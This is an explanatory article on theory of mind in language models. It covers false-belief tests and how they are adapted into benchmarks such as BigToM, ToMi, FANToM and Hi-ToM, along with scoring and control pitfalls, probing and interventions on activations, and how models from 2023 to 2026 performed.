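# Theory of Mind in Large Language Models: Measuring It and Finding It in the Model's Activations

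## What is theory of mind, and where in a transformer could it be found?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists have studied it in chimpanzees and children since the 1970s, mostly with short scenes in which somebody holds a mistaken belief. More recently, researchers have given written versions of these scenes to large language models, and some have also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to the test format can disrupt their performance, so test scores alone don't settle whether a model has theory of mind. Examining activations also matters for safety. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer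 and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may attribute the wrong mental state to someone without the error showing in the text it writes, so a user who judges by the text would think the model had understood.

### The false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because the inferences can be used to make predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had understood what the actor wanted,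 but they conceded that the experiment didn't settle this, because she might have completed a familiar sequence of actions or picked what she would have done in the actor's place.

Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw how to tighten the test. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, retell the argument with a piece of chocolate in a basket. An observer can predict that a hungry person will look in the basket just by knowing that the chocolate is there. As long as the person's belief is true, a correct prediction cannot show whether the observer relied on that belief or on the chocolate's actual location. The test therefore needs a person with a false belief, for whom the two lead to different predictions.

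Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built an experiment on this in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and a child is asked where the character will look on returning. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reprints their abstract, which reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' errors coincided with a failure to remember where the object had been.

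The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith ran with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Two control questions follow, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, so that a child who lost track of the story does not count as failing on belief. All 61 children got both control questions right. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed, all by pointing to where the marble really was. When the experimenters repeated the scene with the marble ending up in a pocket, these 16 children pointed to the pocket, which rules out a habit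 of choosing one particular spot.

Three-year-olds make the same mistake, which psychologists call reality bias. Children worldwide grow out of it, typically before they start school, according to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The entry also describes it as contentious whether infants understand false beliefs and doubtful that apes do.

Bloom and German think failing a false-belief test proves rather little, since the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations and understand exactly what the question asks. Three-year-olds also fail a version with an out-of-date photograph, in which nobody has a false belief. Bloom and German think a pass is more informative, but *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that a child could pass by assuming people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any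 belief to Sally. This objection is stronger for a language model than for a four-year-old, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people look for things where they left them.

People can also have beliefs about other people's beliefs, and reasoning about these takes second-order theory of mind, which children develop one to three years after the first-order kind. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which Murat leaves chocolate in a drawer and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her through the window, but she doesn't notice him. Children are asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who says "toy box" could be reporting either where the chocolate is or where Murat believes it is. To separate these, the researchers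 had the mother move the chocolate again, to the TV stand, while both siblings were out of the room. The chocolate is then in the TV stand, Murat believes it is in the toy box, and Ayla thinks he believes it is in the drawer. Most of the 72 five- and six-year-olds tested failed, and 65% of the wrong answers were the toy box, so these children had worked out what Murat believed but not what Ayla thought he believed.

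### Noor and the milk pitcher

The running example comes from BigToM, a set of stories that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) generated to test language models in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Noor, a barista, wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, but a coworker who did not hear the order swaps it for almond milk. In the true-belief condition, Noor sees the swap. In the false-belief condition, she does not see it and still believes that the pitcher holds oat milk.

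Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each version with a statement about the milk. They labelled the statement twice, once from the perspective of Noor, the protagonist, and once from that of an oracle, an all-knowing observer.

| Version | Statement | Noor's view | Oracle's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
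| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

In the top half of the table, the two columns agree, so nothing a model does there can show whether it has kept Noor's view separate from the facts. This is Dennett's point again, and it applies to a model's activations as much as to its answers. The top half is still needed because a model that always said "oat milk" would get every false-belief question about Noor right, and only the version in which she sees the swap would expose it.

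### How a transformer processes the story

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as

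$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer's two parts add. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads, and these carry information from one position to another. At position $i$ a head adds

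$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

to the stream. The weights $a_{ij}$ settle how much the head takes from each position $j$; they sum to one, and the model computes them afresh for every text. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training has fixed, settle what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Where a head reads from and what it copies are thus separate matters, and researchers can study them separately. All the vectors that a model computes along the way, in the stream and inside the heads, go by the name of activations.

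After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the final vector into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the text ends with "Noor believes the pitcher contains", we read the model's answer by comparing the probabilities of "oat" and "almond".

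The condition $j \le i$ in the sum means that a head can read only from its own position and earlier ones (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). This limits where to look for Noor's belief. The two versions of the story are identical up to the last sentence, which begins "Noor sees" in one and "Noor does not see" in the other, so a model computes the same activations for everything before that point, including the oat milk and the swap. Any difference in activations between a Noor who believes "oat" and one who believes "almond" must arise in the rest of that sentence, in the question, or at the position where the model produces its answer. To answer from the story, the model must combine the milk Noor poured with the fact that she missed the swap, and only attention heads can move that information across the text.

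Models built on this plan differ in their training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of good replies, and often then on human ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before it answers. These steps become part of the model's input, so part of an inference about Noor can take place in the written text, and activations recorded at the end of the story may capture only the beginning of that inference.

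Examining activations also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private. Zhu and colleagues studied two instruction-tuned models with about seven billion weights each, and Bortoletto and colleagues studied twelve base and fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion. None of these is a reasoning model, and all are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

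### Answers, decodable information and causes

Researchers can study a model's answers, what they can decode from its activations, and what its answers causally depend on, but the results may not agree.

Answers are the easiest to collect but the hardest to interpret, because the model may reach them through shortcuts like the one about where people last saw things. Decoding usually means training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "true for Noor" from activations. If the probe succeeds on new stories, those activations contain information about the label. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against concluding more than this, since the model may not use that information.

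A probe can find information in the residual stream that no later computation uses, because whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found an example in a model that had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but altering the activations there had no effect on the output; the influence began only near layer 36. The experiment covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the layer numbers mean little for other models, but one clear case is enough to show that decodable information isn't necessarily used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some activations changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. The problem also arises in studies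 of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

To find out which parts of a model cause its answers, researchers have to intervene on them. They can delete a component and see whether the answers get worse, which shows that the model needed the component but not what it was for. A more informative test is to copy an activation from the run in which Noor sees the swap into the run in which she misses it, and check whether the answer changes from oat to almond. If it does, the answer depends on something in that activation. But the activation might encode only that Noor saw her coworker, with her belief about the milk not yet computed, and researchers need further controls to distinguish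 the two.

### Whose belief?

In this literature, "belief" can refer to what a character believes, what is true in the story, or what the model itself accepts as true. The table above covers Noor's belief and the true state of the story, but not what the model accepts as true. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless treat the oracle's view as the model's own, and describe activations that track it as reflecting the model's "own belief status". Bortoletto and colleagues likewise write of beliefs of "self and others". The model has all the oracle's information because it has read the whole story, but it can follow a story without accepting it as true. If a story states that the moon is made of cheese, the oracle's label for that sentence is "true", and a model that follows the story should track that label. Asked outside the story what the moon is made of, the same model will answer "rock". A probe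 trained on oracle labels finds the facts of the story. Noor's pitcher exists only in the story, so we can't use it to distinguish those facts from what the model itself holds true.

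## How is a theory-of-mind test given to a language model?

To give the Sally-Anne test to a language model, researchers need a text, a question and a rule for deciding which answers are correct. They also need hundreds or thousands of versions, since one right answer could be luck, and they usually generate these with a computer program or another language model. Stories generated this way share patterns, which a model may use to answer without tracking anyone's beliefs. Much of the work on test design since 2019 has focused on preventing shortcuts that earlier tests allowed.

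### Stories from templates

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, found that models could solve the tests then in use without theory of mind, because of biases in the data. They replaced those tests with ToMi, a set of short Sally-Anne stories that a program assembles from a few types of sentence. *TimeToM* (2024), which reuses ToMi, describes the basic plot. Sally moves some celery from a basket to a box, and Anne has either left the room beforehand or stayed to watch. The model must then say where the celery is, where it was at the beginning and where Anne will look for it. The program records every character's beliefs as it generates the story, and this record supplies the correct answers.

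Le and colleagues discard surplus stories until true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories are equally common. Otherwise, a model could score well by always naming the place that is right in most stories. ToMi also scatters irrelevant characters and sentences through the stories, which makes it harder to find the decisive sentence by its position. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) found that some stories leave a container's location unclear, so people rely on common sense about the object and disagree with the official answer. It also found that some second-order questions had wrong official answers. The paper corrected these answers and added a sentence to say where each container is.

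Gandhi and colleagues built BigToM, the source of the Noor story, from a template that specifies a chain of causes rather than the wording of sentences. Each link has a slot: what Noor wants, what she first sees and believes, the event that changes the milk, whether she notices it, and what she does next. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, and the researchers then chose which sentences to include in the story and which to leave for the tested model to infer. The 200 filled templates, with 25 conditions each, produced 5,000 items. The main results come from three tasks.

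In the forward belief task, the story states what Noor saw and the question is what she believes. In the forward action task, the story again states what she saw, but the question is what she will do, so the model has to work out a belief that the text never mentions. If $s$ is what she saw, $d$ what she wants, $b$ her belief and $a$ her action, the full inference is

$$P(a \mid s, d) = \sum_b P(a \mid b, d)\, P(b \mid s)$$

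The backward belief task starts from the action and leaves out whether the character noticed the change:

$$P(b \mid a, d) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b, d) \sum_s P(b \mid s)\, P(s)$$

In one such story, a pearl diver called Mei spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. Since she wants a pearl, her dive suggests that she still expects to find one and missed what the octopus did. This inference is reasonable but not certain, and people agreed with the official answers only 82% of the time in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition.

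BigToM also has controls for specific shortcuts. In one, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink, and the milk stays the same, so a model that treats every unseen event as producing a false belief will answer incorrectly. As another control, half of the conditions include the sentence "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk" before the swap. Many of the models that Gandhi and colleagues tested kept answering with this belief even when Noor later saw the swap. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the versions without the sentence, in which the model has to infer even her first belief.

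Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on stories that GPT-4 had written, which may look circular. They argue that a model can write plausible individual steps and still fail to infer a missing one. They also had Claude 2 write a second set of stories. GPT-4 scored about the same on these as on its own stories, and better than Claude 2 did.

### Conversations and nested beliefs

A narrated story often gives the answer away by mentioning what a character did or didn't see, as in "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". People rarely get such hints in real life, so *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee, the others talk about Linda's golden retriever, and Kailey returns. The model receives the whole transcript and has to work out who heard what from remarks such as "I'll go grab a coffee". When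 asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, it should answer that she doesn't know. The wrong answer, a golden retriever, shares more words with the transcript, so a model that only matches words will choose it.

For each such fact, Kim and colleagues ask six types of question. The model has to say what Kailey believes, once in its own words and once by choosing between two answers. It also has to list everyone who could answer a question about the dog's breed, list everyone who knows that the dog is a golden retriever, and answer yes-or-no versions of both for each person. All six depend on who was present, so a model that has worked this out should get them all right. Kim and colleagues describe success on some and failure on others as "illusory" theory of mind. Kailey has no belief about the breed in this example, so the model must keep track of who knows what, but it doesn't have to represent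 a mistaken belief like Sally's.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) went back to templates in *HI-TOM* to test deeper nesting. In their test, usually written Hi-ToM, five characters enter a room, move an object in turn and leave. The questions range from order zero, which asks where the object really is, to order four, which asks where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. In half of the stories, characters afterwards lie about the object's location, either to everyone or to one person in private. The answer in ToMi is always one of two containers, whereas Hi-ToM offers more locations, and the correct ones are spread fairly evenly over the story, with 19% to 29% in each quarter. The model chooses from 15 options, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), so guessing is right only about 7% of the time.

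Hi-ToM's stories don't show who believes the lies, so the prompt includes a rule that a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. A model can therefore fail the test by misapplying this rule, even if it keeps perfect track of who saw what.

The number of nested beliefs in a question also turns out to be a poor guide to how much reasoning the question requires. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example of a cake that Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch being moved. If everyone knows that everyone saw it, then where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is follows from that one event. They measure the real depth of a question by taking each shorter chain in turn (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), finding the latest event $s_j$ that settles it, and counting the different events:

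$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

By this measure, the story about Murat and Ayla's chocolate is second-order. Ayla believes the chocolate is in the toy box because she moved it there, and she believes Murat thinks it is in the drawer because he put it there. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions and 2.5% (3 of 120) of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions reach their nominal depth. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a simpler question, about either a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's actual location. You et al. wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a separate event, along with control questions that allow simpler solutions. The difference also mattered for people in a small pilot, where participants who could not reread the stories got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right but only 6.7% of the questions without a shortcut.

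### Tests from psychology

Other researchers adapt existing psychological tests. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) uses the Sally-Anne test and the Smarties test, in which a container holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests. In a common written version of the Smarties test, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. No one moves anything, so a model can't pass by recalling where an object was earlier, although it could pass by repeating the label. *CogToM* (2026) adapts a wider range of tests into short scenes with up to five questions each. The questions keep the same form across different social settings, and each has four options, with wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

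Psychologists have checked many of these tests carefully, but they designed them for people who watch a scene. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a written version changes the task. A child watching puppets decides what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that the writer had a reason for including each sentence. One item they discuss introduces a mislabelled hard drive with the words "Yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused, but the character isn't confused because her boss tells her to ignore the label.

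### How researchers collect the answers

The most natural method is to let the model answer freely, but then a person or a program has to grade the text. Kim and colleagues convert the answer into a vector and check whether it is closer to Kailey's view or to the all-knowing view. Nonsense can be closer to the right answer by chance, so they also measure how many words the model's answer shares with the right one. Multiple choice avoids the grading problem, but it shows the model the correct answer and lets it guess. The order of the options can also affect the model's choice, so *Jev-ToM* (2026), which combines 11,117 questions from nine tests, keeps the order the same for its main models.

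Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can do without a written answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used this method on 41 models. In one of their stories, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The text breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers calculate

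$$\log P(\text{garage} \mid \text{text}) - \log P(\text{fridge} \mid \text{text})$$

A positive value is correct here, and a negative one is correct in the version where David is present for the move. The method suits base models, and it also measures how much more probable the model makes one answer than the other. It can't show whether the model would produce either word when generating text freely.

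The prompt can also include a worked example or an instruction to reason step by step. Gandhi and colleagues tried each alone, both together, and neither. For GPT-4 in 2023, a single example without reasoning raised accuracy on false-belief action questions from 81% to 98%. Gandhi and colleagues were more cautious about examples that included reasoning, because a model could solve most items by copying the example's pattern. On Hi-ToM, step-by-step reasoning barely helped the GPT-4 of the time, raising its score from 58% to 60%. Yinghui He and colleagues suspect that on stories with lies, extra reasoning steps gave the model more chances to be misled by the false statements.

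These choices can change a model's result. Trott and colleagues gave 21 instruction-tuned models the same stories as unfinished sentences and as questions in the chat format that the models were trained on. Average accuracy was 59.4% with sentences and 62% with questions, and the best models did not improve. The gap can be much larger. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion weights, second-order stories in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model was near chance when it had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", but almost always right in chat format.

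The base version of the model answered only 11% of questions correctly after seeing a few solved examples, but nearly 100% when the prompt told it to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base model had the ability and lacked only the cue. But the prompt supplied part of the solution by dividing the problem into these two steps. A failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a success may be partly due to the prompt.

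The verb in the test sentence also affects the answer. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". They suggest that "thinks" hints that the belief is wrong. A test that used one verb in its true-belief stories and the other in its false-belief stories could not separate this effect from an understanding of belief.

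### A worked example of scoring

A model that ignores Noor and always reports what is in the pitcher gets every true-belief item right and every false-belief item wrong, for an average of 50%. A model that always names the milk Noor poured gets the opposite results and the same average. Both score 0% on joint accuracy, the share of scenarios in which a model answers both versions correctly. The last row of the table shows Zhu and colleagues' 2024 result for Mistral-7B-Instruct on BigToM's forward belief task.

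| Model | True belief | False belief | Average | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports the true state | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always reports the original state | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses between the two answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 33% | 64% | 31% |

Mistral averages 64%, but its joint accuracy is only six points better than guessing. Its 33% on false-belief items is worse than guessing, so it tended to answer with the real contents of the pitcher rather than guessing. Given its true-belief and false-belief scores, its joint accuracy could only have been between 28% and 33%. When a model gets nearly all true-belief items right, its joint accuracy is close to its false-belief score. Joint accuracy is more informative when both scores are middling. A model with 60% on each could have a joint accuracy anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending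 on how often it gets both versions of the same story right.

Other papers use similar names for different measures. In Hi-ToM, joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered all lower-order questions about the same story correctly. The joint score in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) requires correct answers to all questions about a story, and a score used by Kim and colleagues requires correct answers to all six types of question about a fact. All three are stricter than a plain average, but their values aren't comparable with one another or with the 31% above.

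### Controls for a sound test

Control questions like those in the Sally-Anne test are just as useful for testing models. ToMi and Hi-ToM include questions about where the object really is, and FANToM includes factual questions about what people said.

The order in which a story mentions things needs to vary too. Trott and colleagues mention both locations twice in each story and vary which comes first and which comes last. Steele and colleagues also report the difference in accuracy between the two orders, which they call the order gap. A model that repeats the last colour mentioned would be right in every story with one order and wrong in every story with the other. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time overall but had an order gap of 28 points. It was nearly perfect in one order and right less than three quarters of the time in the other.

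Both candidate answers should appear in the text, or the model can copy the only one available. Steele and colleagues showed this with a model of three billion weights on second-order questions. When the story mentioned one colour, the model was right 94% of the time. When it mentioned both the believed colour and the real one, accuracy fell to 28%, well below chance. General knowledge can also favour one answer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Test designers can rule this out by adding a second version of the story in which Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom.

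A model may also have been trained on the test itself. The Sally-Anne story is in many textbooks and articles, so researchers write new items, but later models may have been trained on those too. Trott and colleagues reused stories they had written for a 2023 study, and many of the models they tested came out after that. Hu and colleagues add that when a model is available only through a company's servers, the company may train it on the items it failed. The model would then pass those items without having become any better at reasoning about beliefs, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that no longer change.

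Finally, researchers have to measure how well people do on the test, not assume that they get everything right. In Trott and colleagues' study, 613 people answered one item each, and 82.7% of them were right. Kim and colleagues had graduate students in computer science answer 32 sets of questions, a much smaller and less typical sample. People and models should also get the same help. Gandhi and colleagues' participants saw a worked example first, so they should be compared with a model that has also seen one.

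### What internal analysis requires

A test with all these controls may still be unsuitable for studying activations. Researchers usually compare a model's activations on two texts, and the texts need to differ in a single fact so that any difference in activations can be traced to that fact. The two versions of the Noor story come close, but the false-belief version always contains the word "not" ("Noor does not see"), so a probe could distinguish them by detecting the negation without detecting Noor's belief.

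The extra words also shift the position of every token after them. This matters in an interchange intervention, where researchers copy an activation from one run into another and have to know which position in the second text corresponds to the original one. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by recording activations only at the last token, which every text has. This is enough for a probe, but it can't show where in the story the relevant information arose.

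Steele and colleagues designed their stories to meet these needs. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol "sees Anna but not Ben". In the matched version, she sees Ben but not Anna. Both versions contain the same words, including "not", and if the names have the same number of tokens, every later word keeps its position. The answer is always a colour, so the researchers can read it from a few probabilities at one position. CausalToM, a set of stories made for tracing how models work out beliefs, also follows a fixed template. Stories like these vary little, and a mechanism found in them may not be the one a model uses in a FANToM conversation.

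The model must also pass the test, since otherwise there is no correct computation to find. Researchers must have its weights as well. Steele and colleagues found that three models with about 3 billion weights failed their basic task, while three with about 7 billion passed. They intervened on models with 7 and 14 billion weights. They also tested larger commercial models, but examined only their answers.

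## How well do models do, and what do their scores show?

By early 2026, reasoning models answered nearly every standard false-belief story correctly. Researchers still disagree about whether this shows theory of mind, because some small changes to the stories lead to wrong answers and models can pass some tests by following a simple rule. The newest studies cover models released up to 2025, so the failures they report may not extend to the leading models of late 2026.

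### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Michal Kosinski started the debate in February 2023 with a preprint, *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*. For the 2024 version in *PNAS*, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do. Hu and colleagues call the conclusion controversial: either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models, or the classic tests don't measure it.

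Also in 2023, van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on harder material, including higher-order beliefs and non-literal language. Some instruction-tuned models outperformed the children. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave five kinds of test to 250 adults and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, running each model in 15 separate chats.

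People and models both scored at ceiling on false beliefs, according to a summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony but struggled to detect faux pas. LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people on faux pas, possibly because it was biased towards attributing ignorance. Someone who commits a faux pas doesn't realise the remark will hurt, so a model that always assumes ignorance will pass. The broader *ToMBench* (2024) found GPT-4 ahead of people on false beliefs, but its average over all tasks was 75.3%, compared with 85.4% for people. False-belief stories were thus among the first social tests on which models caught up with people, and a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the others.

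In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn repeated the tests from the study with children. On some of those tests, most models from 2023 had scored below the children. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning mode on and off. A model received full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right. All the models got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories. Only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the second-order ones, where it credited one character with another's knowledge.

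The models were almost as good at explaining why characters lie, joke or pretend. Two lost marks on a story in which a boy spills flour everywhere while cleaning the kitchen, and his father walks in and says how clean it is. Both considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't seen the flour yet. Claude made no mistakes on questions with up to five levels of intention when reasoning was turned on.

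There were only three Sally-Anne stories at each level, all with much the same structure, and the test is famous. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. The models also improved on other kinds of task, so De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognising the test explains the results, but they accept that it could have helped on these stories.

They also reprint benchmark scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for slightly older models. The table shows some of these scores, in per cent. The ToMi columns are for a reworded version of that test, and the last column counts only cases where the model got every FANToM question right.

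| Model | BigToM | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | FANToM, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 96.4 | 44.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 38.5 | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.8 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 37.9 |
| o1-preview | 98.3 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 95.2 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.2 | 99.5 | 28.5 | 1.9 |

BigToM no longer separates these models, but FANToM still does. On ToMi, the reasoning model o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36% of the true-belief ones, so it often attributed a false belief to a character who had none. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose by 37 points and its true-belief score fell by the same amount, leaving its average at 64%. At high effort, it could have been right on both stories in at most 28.5% of matched pairs.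 False-belief scores alone would have made this change of bias look like a large improvement. Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect, as o1's true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more effort.

### Do small changes still break performance?

Weeks after Kosinski's preprint, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to such stories could reverse the results. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and give such failures more weight than a high average score. A model that has only learned to go by the label will pass any number of ordinary versions but fail the one with the transparent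 bag. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, by Shapira and colleagues, tested a wider set of altered stories and attributed the models' successes to shallow heuristics.

One reply is that the altered stories test more than theory of mind. To work out what Sam believes, a model must also know that people can see through transparent plastic. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. Hu and colleagues add that as models improve, test items will have to become more complex and will increasingly measure other abilities, such as keeping track of many characters or reasoning about physical objects. Strachan and colleagues found that people also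 do worse on the altered stories, although still much better than the models tested.

These replies make the failures weaker evidence about belief in particular. They don't make the model any better at predicting people, since someone who relies on it to say what Sam thinks will still get the wrong answer.

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's published stories, so de Haan and colleagues wrote fourteen new ones based on the same principles. Claude had no trouble with ten of them when reasoning was on, but earned 70% of the marks on those ten when it was off. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys himself.

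No model solved the other four stories. Two used a transparent container, and only GPT-5 earned even half marks on them. In the other two, an object lies on top of something, not inside it, so anyone who enters the room can see it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong because the flower is in plain view, though they suspect that solving such stories requires picturing the scene.

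Reasoning models from 2025 therefore still failed some of Ullman's changes, including the best-known one. The transparent container is the clearer failure, because Claude's answer about Adu is defensible. Adu might well turn to the chest before he notices the flower. Without human scores on these stories, we can't say how many people would agree with Claude.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions that were already within their reach, rather than giving them a new way to reason about minds. The Jake story supports this, since Claude found the right answer when asked to explain itself. But the question "Why?" may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. As de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, Claude with reasoning off is also not the same as the base model Anthropic built it from, so the comparison doesn't show what the base model could do.

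### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

Almost all these tests ask a model to describe or predict someone else. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Riemer and colleagues argued that this covers only half of what matters. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to that agent. A model that says Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk shows the literal kind. An assistant in her café would need the functional kind to tell her about the almond milk before she serves the customer. In a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 showed early signs of this gap. They could track beliefs in social scenes but struggled to choose actions based on them.

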